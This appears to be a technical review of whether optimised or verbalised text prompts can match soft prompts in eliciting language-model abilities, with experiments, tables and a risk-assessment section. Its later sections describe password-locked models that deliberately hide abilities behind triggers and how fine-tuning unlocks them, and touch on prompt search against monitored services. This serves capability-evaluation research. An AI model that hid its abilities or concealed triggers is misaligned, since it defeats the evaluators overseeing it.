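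A prompt can still work when its text is split into different tokens. Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, gave models the same text split in unusual ways. The models usually still understood the task, and the differences in their internal states shrank during training in every layer but the last, though they didn't vanish. An unusual split sometimes made a model fail an easy problem or solve one it had otherwise missed. An ordinary instruction would probably survive a few changed splits, but a string of fragments whose effect depends on its exact tokens is more fragile. The relevant score is therefore the one the evaluator measures after writing the prompt out and feeding it back in as text.

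### Making a model answer in German

*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, Akar's bachelor's thesis at ETH Zürich, compares soft prompts, searched text and nearest-token projection on the harmless task of making small chat models answer English questions in German.

Akar first built a steering vector from German and English versions of the same material. Adding it inside the model, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$, pushes the model towards German. Akar recorded the resulting internal values at four layers, just before the reply begins, and then looked for a 20-token suffix after the question that would produce the same values without the steering vector. Both the text search and the soft version targeted these values rather than German text directly. The text search used GCG for 250 steps, and the soft version trained 20 vectors for 150 steps.

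The table gives the share of 30 questions that each model answered in German.

| Model | Strength $\alpha$ | Soft suffix | Searched text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 1 | 96.7% | 53.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2 | 93.3% | 86.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1 | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2 | 70.0% | 96.7% |

Replacing the soft suffixes with their nearest tokens produced no German replies, so a search can find text that nearly always works even when projection fails completely.

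In the last row, text beats the soft suffix by 27 points because both searches minimised the distance to the steered internal values rather than maximising the number of replies in another language. At $\alpha = 2$, the soft suffixes often made Qwen return an empty reply. Akar attributes this to the steering vector being so strong that it pushed the internal values to extremes the model couldn't turn into text. Tokens couldn't match those extreme values as closely as the soft suffixes could, which probably kept the model in a range where it still worked.

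The same mechanism may explain why text did much better on Gemma at the higher strength. If a text suffix can cover only part of the distance to the target, that part may be enough to change the language only when the strength is high.

These samples are small. The 53.3% is 16 of 30 questions, which is compatible with a true rate from about 36% to 70%. When Akar repeated that run with more precise weights, the rate was 70.0%. The difference between 93.3% and 86.7% is two questions.

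The choice of target mattered as much as the choice between vectors and tokens. Akar also ran GCG for the same number of steps to make the reply start with a fixed German sentence. On Gemma, this produced German replies to only 36.7% of the questions, compared with 86.7% for the activation target at $\alpha = 2$. An evaluator whose search fails should try a different loss before concluding that no text works.

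The position of the searched text also affected the success rate. On Gemma at $\alpha = 2$, the rate fell from 86.7% to 60.0% when Akar placed the text before the question instead of after it. Soft prompts usually go before the input, but a text prompt can go anywhere the user can type, so the search should try positions both before and after the question.

In all these runs, each question had its own suffix. That is a weak form of success, since one prompt should elicit an ability on many questions. Akar therefore also trained single suffixes on 20 questions and tested them on 30 new ones. The success rate on the new questions was 73.3% for Gemma-2-2B, 80.0% for Qwen3-1.7B and 96.7% for Llama-3.2-3B.

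Akar then tried these suffixes on other models, using the 20 training questions. The Llama suffix worked on 95% of the questions with a smaller Llama model. The Qwen suffix worked on 95% with the similar-sized Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 60% with Qwen3-4B. The Gemma suffix worked on 65% with an older model of the same size and 5% with the larger Gemma-2-9B. But when a language model rewrote the Gemma suffix as fluent text halfway through the search, the resulting suffix worked on every test question with Gemma-2-9B. The first suffix probably depended on quirks of one model, while a readable request for German has the same meaning for any model that understands it.

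Akar does not report a score for the most obvious comparison, the plain request "Please answer in German", or for the models with no suffix. Akar used that request as a starting point for the search, and after 250 steps the results were about the same as from a row of x's. Chat models usually follow such a request, so it would probably have matched or beaten much of what the search found. If so, the search at $\alpha = 1$ missed an easy text prompt for nearly half the questions on Gemma. The result is therefore better evidence about how search performs than about a hidden ability. To avoid this problem, the evaluator should always score the plain request first.

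### How much of the gain searched text recovers

Baser and colleagues made a more demanding comparison. They started with models whose weights had been edited to replace particular facts, so that a model might say a certain quarterback is a midfielder. They then looked for a single prefix that would restore the original answers. They trained it on 1,000 edited facts and tested it on 1,000 others, so it couldn't succeed by storing the answers.

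Averaged over three models and five editing methods, a soft prefix of 16 vectors restored the original model's top answer for 80.1% of the test facts. Text found by GCG, limited to token sequences that a user can produce by typing, restored 49.0%. The researchers don't report how often the edited models gave the original answer with no prefix, so text recovered at most $49.0/80.1 = 61\%$ of the soft prefix's gain. If the edited models already gave the original answer for 10% of the facts, that share would be $(49-10)/(80-10) = 56\%$.

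The table also has Wen and colleagues' results on GPT-2 Large, which are older but do include a baseline. The figures for edited facts are averages over the five editing methods.

| Source and task | Model | Baseline | Soft prompt | Searched text | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baser and colleagues, edited facts | GPT2-XL | not reported | 77.6% | 52.4% | at most 68% |
| Baser and colleagues, edited facts | GPT-J | not reported | 79.2% | 48.4% | at most 61% |
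| Baser and colleagues, edited facts | Llama 3 8B | not reported | 83.4% | 46.2% | at most 55% |
| Wen and colleagues, film reviews | GPT-2 Large | 80.8% | 93.4% | 88.1% | 58% |
| Wen and colleagues, news topics, full data | GPT-2 Large | 58.3% | 92.8% | 77.1% | 54% |
| Wen and colleagues, news topics, 4 examples per class | GPT-2 Large | 58.3% | 79.9% | 74.2% | 73% |
| Wen and colleagues, news topics, 2 examples per class | GPT-2 Large | 58.3% | 74.9% | 70.9% | 76% |

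Direct search recovers far more of the gain than projection usually does, but it often fails to recover a third to a half of it. If the models never answered in German unprompted, the recovered shares in the German experiment would be similar or higher: 55% and 93% on Gemma, and 86% and 138% on Qwen.

The news results suggest that some of the gain text prompts miss comes from details of the training data that vectors can store but a few tokens can't. Going from four examples per class to the full dataset raised the soft prompt's accuracy by 13 points and the text prompt's by only 3. This wider gap doesn't show that text misses more of the model's own ability. Prompt length and position may also have affected the gap, because the small-data runs used three tokens at the end of the input and the full-data runs used ten at the start. An evaluator could still train the calendar prompts on several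 amounts of data and see whether the gap grows in the same way.

That explanation fits the edited facts less well, since the test facts were new and the answers varied. Some of the gap on those facts may come from the search itself. The soft prefix also had the advantage of a loss term, absent from the text search, for matching the original model's full predictions.

Other evidence supports the same conclusion but doesn't measure what share of a soft prompt's effect text can recover. Wang, Zhu and Shi (2025), in *Distribution Prompting*, searched for five-token prompts that would make a model's next-token probabilities match a chosen target. Soft prompts generally came closer than text, and prompts that mixed the two improved as more of the five positions became soft. The task and prompt length were held fixed, so the difference comes from restricting positions to real tokens.

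### How search budget changes the result

More search steps help less and less. In Akar's runs with one suffix for many questions, the loss fell quickly at first and changed little after 100 of the 250 steps. A flat loss curve looks the same whether the search has reached the best available text or is stuck in a local optimum.

Restarting from different texts is often a better use of the same computing time. Wang, Zhu and Shi found that the final loss could differ a lot between starting points. On small datasets, Wen and colleagues needed about five minutes per run with GPT-2 Large, and repeated the search 100 times. The evaluator can include the best handwritten prompt and the plain request among the starting points. But with many restarts, the best score will be partly luck, so the evaluator should choose the winner on one set of dates and measure it on another.

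Longer prompts give the search more options but also make overfitting easier. When Wen and colleagues searched for text to reproduce an image, longer prompts always scored better on the search objective, but prompts of about 16 tokens produced the images closest to the original.

Very short prompts are easier to search exhaustively. In the maths experiment from *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*, two vectors closed 51% of the gap to the model with extra reinforcement learning, and 32 closed 90%. If one calendar vector already gives most of the gain, the evaluator can try every one-token text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and 100 dates, that takes five million short runs and shows whether any one-token text in that position elicits the ability on those dates. The same search for two tokens takes 250 billion runs.

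The soft prompt's budget also affects the recovered share. An earlier run of the same maths prompt closed 92.6% of the gap at its best point and 85.7% at the end of training. A text prompt that closed 50% of the gap would have a recovered share of 54% against the first figure and 58% against the second. Evaluators should report how long they ran both searches and how they chose the final prompts.

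The evaluator can judge how much a failed search shows by running the same search on a task where a good text prompt is already known. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* uses a suitable setup, which takes a natural prompt and searches for a different one that has the same effect on the model. For the calendar case, the evaluator could pick another conversion task that the model does well when given a plain instruction, hide the instruction from the search, and give the search the same number of examples, steps and restarts. If the search recovers 90% of the instruction's gain on that task but almost none of the calendar gain, the failure is some evidence that no text of that length works. If it recovers only 20% on the known task, its failure on the calendar task is better explained by a weak search than by a limit of the model.

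## Putting a soft prompt into words, or into longer text

A text can have the same effect as a soft prompt without resembling its vectors or matching its length. For instance, a plain request to answer in German may work as well as vectors trained to produce German answers. An evaluator can therefore try to work out how the model interprets the vectors and write that down, instead of searching over tokens. Researchers call this verbalisation. It produces ordinary sentences that a person can check and correct. To test whether the sentences bring out the ability, the evaluator uses them as a prompt on new questions, without the vectors.

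### Asking a model about its own vectors

The simplest approach is to ask the model what the vectors mean. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* tried this with its soft prompts for adding and multiplying numbers. When the researchers asked the model to elaborate on the vectors alone, it wrote fragments in Hebrew, Greek and other scripts.

During training, a list of numbers had always followed the vectors. When the researchers kept such a list in their question, the answers made sense. When they asked for the task prompt of the addition vectors followed by "53, 93", the model wrote a question about the sum of the two numbers and answered it correctly. With multiplication vectors, it restated the input as "Multiply 53 by 93."

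This is probably because training shapes the vectors only for their effect on what follows them in one fixed layout, and doesn't prepare them to be asked about. The researchers suggest that when the model is asked about the vectors alone, it echoes something near their closest token, the musical symbol mentioned earlier.

Even in context, the descriptions were unreliable. With the soft prompt for adding one-digit numbers, the model gave the right sum 96% of the time but usually described its task as continuing a sequence. The study gives sample answers rather than success rates. It also doesn't report how the model describes "53, 93" without the vectors, so some of the correct descriptions may be guesses based on the two numbers alone.

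### Describing, summarising and testing

In the same study's object-detection experiments, which use the model Qwen3-VL-8B, asking about the vectors failed in two ways. Alone, the model treated them as the space character from which they had started. With an image and the usual question in place, the vectors made the model list object positions instead of explaining anything. The researchers therefore asked about the images:

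1. Put the trained vectors in their usual place and ask the model to describe the objects it is meant to detect, once for each training image.
2. Condense all the descriptions into one general instruction.
3. Remove the vectors, add the instruction to the standard question, and measure accuracy on new images.

They also ran these steps without the vectors. This control matters because the descriptions contain information from the training images, which could improve the prompt even if the vectors contributed nothing.

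They tested the recipe on 20 image domains, including aerial photographs, documents and X-rays, with ten labelled images for training. The table gives average precision and the share of the best soft prompts' gain that each text recovered.

| Prompt | Score | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|
| Names of the objects only (baseline) | 10.8 | 0% |
| Handwritten instructions | 11.3 | 13% |
| GEPA | 11.6 | 21% |
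| Describe and summarise, without vectors | 12.2 | 36% |
| Describe and summarise, with vectors | 12.5 | 44% |
| DetPO | 12.5 | 44% |
| Best soft prompts | 14.7 | 100% |

The verbalised prompts recovered $(12.5 - 10.8)/(14.7 - 10.8) \approx 44\%$ of the gain, but the recipe recovered about 36% without any soft prompt. An evaluator who only wants to know whether text can bring out the ability can count the full 44%, since the source of the text doesn't matter. However, the vectors account for only 0.3 of the 1.7 points gained, so the result is weak evidence that the recipe put their meaning into words.

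Even the average gain of 0.3 points may be due to chance. Using the vectors improved the text on ten domains, by 1.9 points on average, and made it worse on the other ten, by 1.4, so the standard error of the average change is at least 0.37. The vectors helped most on aerial photographs, raising the text's score from 5.5 to 9.6, and on documents, raising it from 8.2 to 10.8. Each of these categories contains only two domains, so the pattern needs a larger test. The researchers think the vectors helped because they made the model mention finer details of the objects.

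GEPA and DetPO are gradient-free text searches in which a language model writes new candidate prompts. Their prompts were hundreds or thousands of tokens long, while most of the soft prompts were one to three vectors, so extra length alone didn't close the gap.

With a separate question for each type of object, DetPO's score rose to 15.3, and rescoring the detections raised it to 17.5. Both scores are above the best soft prompts' 14.7. The comparison is uneven because the soft prompts had to find every type of object in one call, and the study doesn't report how they would do with separate calls. But users who can only send text can still ask separate questions. On average over these 20 domains, text alone therefore reached the soft prompts' level by using more calls, and the 44% reflects the single-call format as well as the limits of verbalisation.

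On medical images, every soft prompt, text prompt and LoRA fine-tune of the general model scored 1.0 or less, while a specialist detector fine-tuned on the same few images reached 35.3. The researchers conclude that the general model lacks the necessary knowledge. That is plausible, but the specialist's success shows that the examples contained enough to learn from, so the general model's training may also have contributed to its low scores. Either way, the soft prompts produced no gain on these images that text could recover.

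### Moving the vectors and the words to another model

The researchers also loaded the vectors, unchanged, into a newer model, Qwen3.5-9B, and compared them with their verbalised text on that model. The vectors did better on 18 of the 20 domains and averaged 2.3 points higher. On pictures of lacrosse matches, the vectors scored 17.1 and the text scored 7.1. The text averaged 9.3, below the 9.9 that the newer model scored with object names alone.

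This suggests that the descriptions left out something useful that the vectors conveyed even to a model they weren't trained for, though a better description might capture it. The vectors' benefit is also uncertain, since the study gives their average on the newer model as 10.7 in one table and 11.6 in another. Readable text that works on one model doesn't always work on another, so it makes sense for evaluators to test a verbalised prompt on the model in question.

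These figures are uncertain because nearly all the scores come from single training runs. When the researchers retrained soft prompts for eight domains with different random seeds, the scores varied by 28% of their mean. If every domain varied that much independently, the soft-prompt average of 14.7 would have a standard error of about 1.2 points. With the other scores held fixed, the recovered share would be 33% if that average were one standard error higher and 63% if it were one standard error lower.

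The average gain of 14.7 is also somewhat inflated, because the researchers tried the vectors before and after the text question in each domain and kept whichever position scored better on the test images. With one fixed position, the average gain was 14.2, and the verbalised text would account for 50% of it. Choosing settings on a few held-out training images can also mislead. When the researchers did this for a different model, Gemma-4-12B, the chosen soft prompts looked 11.0 points better than the control on those images but gained only 0.8 points on the test images.

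### Recovering a text that is known to exist

Verbalisation would be easier to judge on a task where some text definitely has the desired effect. Hu, Koyejo and Potts built such a task in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026). They told Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that it loved an animal, such as cats, and had it continue lists of numbers. They collected 10,000 of these lists, none of which mentions an animal. Then they removed the instruction and tried to recover it from the numbers alone.

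A short derivation shows why this should be possible. Let $s^*$ be the hidden instruction, $s$ any other prompt, and $p_s$ the model's predictions with prompt $s$. The expected loss on the number lists is

$$\ell(s) = H(p_{s^*}) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{s^*} \,\|\, p_s)$$

The first term is the randomness of the lists themselves, which no prompt can remove. The second measures how far the predictions with $s$ are from those with $s^*$. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the predictions are identical. So on average no prompt, whether text or vectors, can beat the original instruction. (The real lists fit the derivation only roughly, because the researchers filtered them and the sampling left out unlikely tokens.)

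Their method, SALVE, first trains a soft prompt of 128 vectors on the lists. The vectors take the place of the system prompt, which normally holds the developer's instructions. The researchers then ask the model to repeat its system prompt. They follow the lesson of the arithmetic experiment by keeping the vectors in the position where they were trained.

The model sometimes answers with a stock phrase such as "You are a helpful assistant", so SALVE builds the answer one sentence at a time. Each round starts with four partial prompts. SALVE samples 16 possible next sentences for each, measures the loss of all 64 resulting prompts on 256 training examples, and keeps the best four. Over twelve rounds it tests 768 candidates, compared with 128,000 for the token search described earlier. But most of the token search's candidates are gibberish, whereas SALVE's are sentences the model already associates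 with the vectors.

The researchers ran each method five times for each of four animals. The "animal chosen" column shows how often the model named the right animal as its favourite when given the recovered text.

| Prompt | Loss on new lists | Animal chosen | Texts naming the animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | 0.410 | 98% | – |
| SALVE | 0.437 | 88% | 18 of 20 |
| SALVE, sampling whole answers | 0.441 | 86% | 18 of 20 |
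| LARGO, an earlier verbalisation method | 0.449 | 38% | 7 of 20 |
| Gumbel-softmax search | 0.452 | 9% | 0 of 20 |
| Greedy coordinate gradient | 0.470 | 7% | 0 of 20 |
| Prompts written by GPT-5.4-mini | 0.551 | 9% | 0 of 20 |
| No prompt | 0.523 | 4% | – |

SALVE's text recovered 76% of the original instruction's reduction in loss and 89% of its effect on the favourite animal. One recovered prompt described an assistant "with a profound love for cats". Building the answer sentence by sentence made little difference here, so most of the recovery came from asking the model about the vectors in the right place.

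The Gumbel-softmax search found gibberish that recovered 63% of the reduction in loss but only 5% of the effect on the favourite animal. Its tokens matched the statistics of the number lists without conveying the preference behind them. A text found by search can therefore do well on the kind of data used in the search and still fail to reproduce the behaviour that produced the data. For the calendar ability, the evaluator should compare texts on dates from other centuries and questions in other formats, as well as on dates like those in training.

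GPT-5.4-mini failed because a list of numbers doesn't reveal a love of cats. When Hu and colleagues used data that showed the instruction openly, several of the other methods also recovered related prompts. A calendar task is also easy to recognise from a few worked examples, but describing it may not be enough to make a model do it well. Verbalisation is most useful if the vectors contain something the examples don't make obvious, such as a method for doing the task.

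In this experiment, the researchers knew that a text equivalent existed because the behaviour came from a text. The high recovery rate shows that verbalisation can work, but a soft prompt trained on correct answers may have no text equivalent.

### Describing a new word

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) also started from behaviours that are easy to put into words. For each of seven behaviours, they added one new word to the vocabulary of Gemma-3-4B-IT and trained only its vector, so that asking for "a [new word] answer" produced, for instance, single-sentence answers. Then they asked the model twelve open questions about each word, had a stronger model summarise the replies into a prompt, and used that prompt in place of the word.

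On average, the trained vector closed 92% of the gap between the model's normal behaviour and the training examples, and the written description closed 83%, so the description recovered about 90% of the vector's effect ($83/92$). But for one word, which made the model overuse "like", the description recovered only about a third of the effect, perhaps because the replies showed the habit without describing it.

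Single words did much worse. When the researchers asked the model for synonyms of each new word, the best synonym closed 39% of the gap on average. Some of these synonyms would never occur to a person. In an informal test, the model offered "lack" as a synonym for the word that meant single-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" then cut its average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same odd request also shortened the replies of Gemini-2.5-Flash, a separate model, from a median of 37 sentences to 4. A text with the right effect can thus be an ordinary English word and still be hard to find by thinking about what it means. (In this case, of course, a user could just ask for one sentence.)

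### Reading the vectors from inside the model

Other methods use the model's internal values instead of its answers to questions. *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts* (Ramati, Gottesman and Geva, 2024) introduced one called InSPEcT. It runs the soft prompt through the model and copies the resulting internal values at one layer. In a separate run, it gives the model a list of task descriptions that ends in placeholder tokens, replaces the placeholders' values with the copied ones, and lets the model continue the list. The continuation often describes the soft prompt's task.

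For soft prompts that classified film reviews, news articles and subjective sentences, the best descriptions named every class and closely matched handwritten ones. Descriptions were generally better for longer and more accurate soft prompts. But Ramati and colleagues say the descriptions aren't replacements for the vectors, because they don't necessarily make the model answer with the class labels.

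InSPEcT may still help an evaluator work out what a soft prompt has learned. The researchers trained soft prompts on a dataset where certain words give away the answer. When those words appeared in the descriptions, the model was also more likely to favour the answers linked to them. If a description of the calendar soft prompt mentioned "add 11", the evaluator would have reason to check whether the prompt had merely learned the eighteenth-century gap.

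Kongsomjit and colleagues instead trained a translator, the second model mentioned earlier. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 539 pairs, each consisting of a soft prompt and the written instructions for its task, with ten paraphrases of each instruction. For a new soft prompt, the translator writes ten candidate prompts, and the one that scores best on the training examples becomes the final prompt.

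These translations reached 32% of the soft prompts' score, compared with only 13% for InSPEcT's descriptions, again without subtracting a baseline. About 84% of them did at least as well as a generic prompt with no information about the task, so most contained something useful. The translations also worked at least as well on GPT-4o-mini, unlike the image descriptions that failed on a newer model.

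The 32% is weak evidence of how much text could recover, because the translator learned to imitate instructions that scored hardly any better. The researchers point out that it learned to describe what a task is but not how to solve it. To describe a method, it would need training texts that include one.

Researchers have also trained models to put ordinary internal states into words. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains a model to answer questions about internal states inserted into its input. A natural language autoencoder consists of two models trained together, one to turn an internal state into text and the other to rebuild the state from that text.

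*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B with questions about details such as an essay writer's native language, using 32 phrasings. With almost every phrasing, the model answered more accurately when it read descriptions of its own internal states than when it read the document. So, much as in the evaluator's problem, the model's internal states contained knowledge that direct questions failed to bring out. But each description applies to only one document and requires white-box access to make, so the method doesn't give users a prompt they can reuse.

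A good reconstruction also doesn't prove that a description is true. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found a case in which the wording of an explanation helped rebuild the internal state although the explanation was false. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, warns that strong performance at describing internal states doesn't show that the describing model analysed them. An evaluator can avoid this problem by testing every description as a prompt and measuring its effect.

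### Using vectors only to write instructions

A soft prompt can also help to write text for a model whose weights are unavailable. In *InstructZero*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) fed a soft prompt to an open model, Vicuna, which turned it into a written instruction. They sent the instruction to ChatGPT and scored the answers. They then used the score to choose the next soft prompt by Bayesian optimisation, which statistically estimates how the score depends on the soft prompt's vectors and tries the most promising ones.

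This search needs no gradients from the model under test, and it beat other automatic methods for writing instructions on a variety of tasks. The evaluator could use it to generate more candidates, all in readable text. But it doesn't translate an existing soft prompt, so it can't show what the calendar vectors mean.

### Replacing a few vectors with a long text

A text may need to be much longer than a 20-vector soft prompt to match it. By the earlier estimate, 20 vectors could supply Llama-3.1-8B with about 97,000 bits, as much as some 6,200 random tokens. Golchin, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning* that some models accept inputs of several million tokens. Whether a text can match the soft prompt therefore usually depends on whether the model uses a long text as well as it uses the vectors, rather than on whether the text fits.

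One line of research approaches this from the other side by training vectors to imitate a long text. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, traces the idea to work from 2022 by Wingate and colleagues. In *Cartridges* (2025), a model reads a document $c$ followed by some further text $x$, and the trainer records its predictions for each token of $x$. The trainer then removes the document and adjusts a set of vectors $Z$ until the model makes nearly the same predictions without it:

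$$\min_Z \sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid c, x_{<i}) \,\|\, p_Z(\cdot \mid x_{<i})\big)$$

If the match were perfect, the vectors and the document would be interchangeable for that kind of text, so the vectors have a text equivalent by design. The study trained between 128 and 8,192 positions, and quality improved with more training. Its vectors set internal values, as in prefix-tuning, so the study doesn't show how well input vectors alone would work.

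Other methods shorten the text further but change the model. *Long Context In-Context Compression by Getting to the Gist of Gisting* (2025) describes a method that replaces passages averaging 163 to 3,475 tokens with fewer "gist" tokens and trains all the model's weights along with them. *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) separates such methods from those that leave the model frozen. Only methods that leave the model frozen bear on what vectors can do in the model the evaluator is testing, because a retrained model may have learned to read its new tokens.

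All this work converts text to vectors. It shows that some short sequences of vectors have long text equivalents, but not that the calendar vectors do. An evaluator can also use this approach to check a verbalisation method, by training vectors to imitate a known document, hiding the document, and measuring how much of the document's effect the method recovers.

### Many worked examples

The most direct way to replace a soft prompt with longer text is to put its training examples in the prompt. If each calendar example takes 30 tokens, 450 of them take 13,500 tokens, which many current models can read at once. The theory of ideal predictors described earlier also supports this approach.

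According to *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025), earlier studies found that prompts with hundreds or thousands of examples can work substantially better than prompts with only a few. In *Efficient Many-Shot In-Context Learning with Dynamic Block-Sparse Attention* (2025), such a prompt did nearly as well as changing the model's weights by fine-tuning on the full training set, on a detailed version of the TREC question-sorting task. Accuracy was 88% with 90,000 tokens of examples in the prompt, 83% with fine-tuning on the same pool of examples, and 89% with fine-tuning on the full training set.

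Adding more examples to a prompt doesn't always improve accuracy. *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) found that three examples in the prompt matched fine-tuning on 5,000. Accuracy from prompting fell as the researchers added more examples, while fine-tuning kept improving with more data. Of the two models they tested, the one with 14 billion weights handled long prompts better than the one with 7 billion. An evaluator should try several numbers of examples, since a failure with 450 doesn't rule out success with 10.

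Neither comparison includes soft prompts. Hewitt and colleagues directly compare a soft prompt, in the form of a trained vector, with a text prompt, though the text prompt contained only five examples. For short answers, the examples worked 92% of the time and the vector 74%. For answers containing more numbers, both worked about 97% of the time. When the goal was an answer to which a stronger model, Gemini, would assign a higher probability than the usual answer, the examples worked 28% of the time and the vector 67%. Five examples hardly show what makes an answer probable to another model, whereas people can see what makes an answer short. The vector was also trained on a larger dataset, which provided far more evidence than the five examples, and the researchers didn't test whether hundreds of examples in the prompt would have closed the gap.

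Worked examples can also teach the model to convert dates, as training a soft prompt can, so the evaluator needs the test with unfamiliar centuries here too. If a prompt with only eighteenth-century examples makes the model convert a date in 1850 correctly, the evaluator has probably found a text that brings out the ability. If it doesn't, the evaluator could next try a shorter prompt that names both calendars and gives two or three examples.

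## Judging the risk when users can only send text

Most people reach a language model through a chat window or a programming interface that accepts only text. Interfaces that accept more than text need a separate assessment. Users limited to text can't send the 20 calendar vectors, so the soft prompt's 80% matters for them only if some text has the same effect and one of them can find it. Whether they can find it depends partly on the resources they have for the search.

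### What text-only users have to work with

Text-only users can see the model's replies and ask again. In the calendar example, the best handwritten prompt gets 35% of dates right. If five attempts at the same date were independent, at least one would be right $1 - 0.65^5 \approx 88\%$ of the time, which is more than the soft prompt manages in a single attempt. The real figure would be lower, because a model that gets a date wrong tends to repeat the error. The user also has to recognise the right answer. That's easy with a computer program, which the user can run, but a user who can check dates already has a conversion table and has little need for the model. Evaluators can allow for repeated attempts by counting a question as solved if any of several tries succeeds. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of AI companies'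 practices, lists success within five attempts among the results companies have reported.

Users can also search systematically with the gradient-free methods described earlier, working out each prompt's score from the replies. Some services return token probabilities, which make the search easier because the user can tell that a prompt has raised the right date's probability from 1% to 10% even though the reply is still wrong. With replies alone, the user has to test each prompt on several hundred dates to tell one that scores 45% from one that scores 35%.

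Testing candidate prompts can take many requests. Suppose a service allows 5,000 requests a day and the user tests each candidate on 20 dates. Testing 768 candidates, the number SALVE tried, would take about three days. Testing 128,000, as in the token search described earlier, would take 512 days. That search also needs gradients to choose its candidates.

A user can avoid much of this effort by searching on an open-weight model, where gradients are available, and typing the result into the service. This works best if the text is readable, like Akar's fluent suffix for German replies. A user can also copy a prompt that someone else has posted.

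Users lack access to gradients, and they also can't control how the service handles their text. A company's own instructions usually come first, so a user of the finished product can't put text at the front, where evaluators often place a soft prompt. A text that works only in that position therefore won't work in a chat window. Developers who pay for the programming interface often have more control.

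Services also limit how many requests each user can send, and they watch for misuse. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists classifiers, automated detection, human review and investigations among the company's monitoring tools. Someone who sends thousands of similar strings of gibberish should be fairly easy to spot, though providers are unlikely to look for attempts to elicit a harmless ability such as converting dates.

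### Abilities locked behind a password

An ability can have a text trigger that users have almost no chance of finding. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, built models where this is true by design. A password-locked model does a task well when the prompt contains a password and badly when it doesn't. To make one, they fine-tuned a model on a mixture of two kinds of example:

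$$D_{\text{lock}} = \{(x, y) : y \sim \pi^{\text{weak}}(x)\} \;\cup\; \{(\text{pwd} + x + \text{pwd},\; y) : y \sim \pi^{\text{strong}}(x)\}$$

Here $x$ is a problem, $y$ is the answer the model learns to give, and pwd is the password. For coding, the strong answers $\pi^{\text{strong}}$ came from a fine-tuned model with 7 billion weights, and the weak answers $\pi^{\text{weak}}$ from a model with 1 billion.

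Suppose the password is three tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 50,000. That gives $50{,}000^3 \approx 10^{14}$ possibilities. One person making one guess per second would need about four million years to try them all. A million people making 1,000 guesses a day each would need about 340 years. The same million people could try every two-token password in two and a half days.

Text can trigger all of these abilities, but users could find only the one behind the shorter password, and only if a very large group searched for it. The estimates assume that only the exact password works and that a near miss gives no hint. A trained network may also respond to similar strings, which would shorten the search.

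Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model *exhibits* an ability if it gives good answers to representative inputs, and *possesses* the ability if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. A reasonable prompt can't supply the ability itself, so it may ask the model to imitate a professional translator but may not include a French–English dictionary. If such a prompt exists, the ability is *hidden* from anyone who doesn't currently know one, though they may still be able to find one.

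The researchers then tried to restore the locked abilities by fine-tuning the models without the password. On tasks with long answers, a single good worked example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Reinforcement learning, which used no worked examples, recovered most of the performance on writing code and explaining mistakes in code, but did worse on maths, where the locked model rarely produced a correct answer to reward. In a toy task, small models trained with the lock from the start needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that acquired it later.

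Someone with access to the weights can use one worked example to bring out an ability that a million people guessing at random wouldn't find in a lifetime. Greenblatt and colleagues tested fine-tuning rather than soft prompts, but both rely on gradients. An evaluator who easily trained a soft prompt therefore shouldn't conclude that users could easily find text that brings out the same ability.

Greenblatt and colleagues consider password-locked models a poor fit for measuring how well people search for prompts, because the team made no special effort to stop other prompts from unlocking them. Naturally hidden abilities are also unlikely to depend on a random password, as they do in these models. A model that learned calendar conversion from reference books may convert dates when given text that resembles a reference book, and people can guess to try that.

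Later researchers have used similar locks to keep users from reaching unwanted behaviours. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* describes a 2026 method by Dymkiewicz and colleagues that ties an unwanted behaviour to a password during training, so that the service can block the password. The paper's own method replaces the password with a trained vector and removes it before release, so text-only users cannot send the trigger, much as with the calendar ability. Typed prompts mostly failed to bring the behaviour back on two tasks, while searches with access to the weights partly succeeded on two of three models. The comparison with the calendar case is imperfect because the paper's method trains the model's weights to link the behaviour to the vector, whereas an evaluator trains a soft prompt on a finished model.

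### Whether to count an ability seen only with a soft prompt

One view is that such an ability shouldn't count towards the risk of a text-only service. A risk assessment is about what people can do with the access they have, and these users can't send vectors. Greenblatt and colleagues' definition of possessing an ability fits this view, since it covers what someone could exploit through prompts and leaves out what only fine-tuning can elicit. Counting everything that vectors can do might also lead a company to restrict a useful model because of a score that none of its customers could reproduce.

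Users don't need to send vectors if a text elicits the same ability. In several of the experiments described earlier, text found by search recovered more than half of the soft prompt's gain. Most of those searches used the model's gradients, so the gradient-free methods are better evidence about text-only users. DetPO, the better of the gradient-free methods in the object-detection study, recovered less than half of the gain with one question per image but outperformed the soft prompts with several. An evaluator therefore can't dismiss an ability just because it first appeared with a soft prompt. Dismissing it is more reasonable if the gain comes mainly from arbitrary details of the training answers.

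The opposite view is that the ability should count in full. An evaluator may have only a few weeks and a few colleagues to search for text that elicits the ability, but a popular service has millions of users over several years, and only one of them has to find such text and post it. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* calls for evaluating models at the upper limit of their abilities, to avoid underestimating what people could use them for.

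How much the number of users matters depends on how hard the text is to find. If each of $N$ users independently has a probability $p$ of finding it, the probability that at least one of them succeeds is

$$1 - (1-p)^N$$

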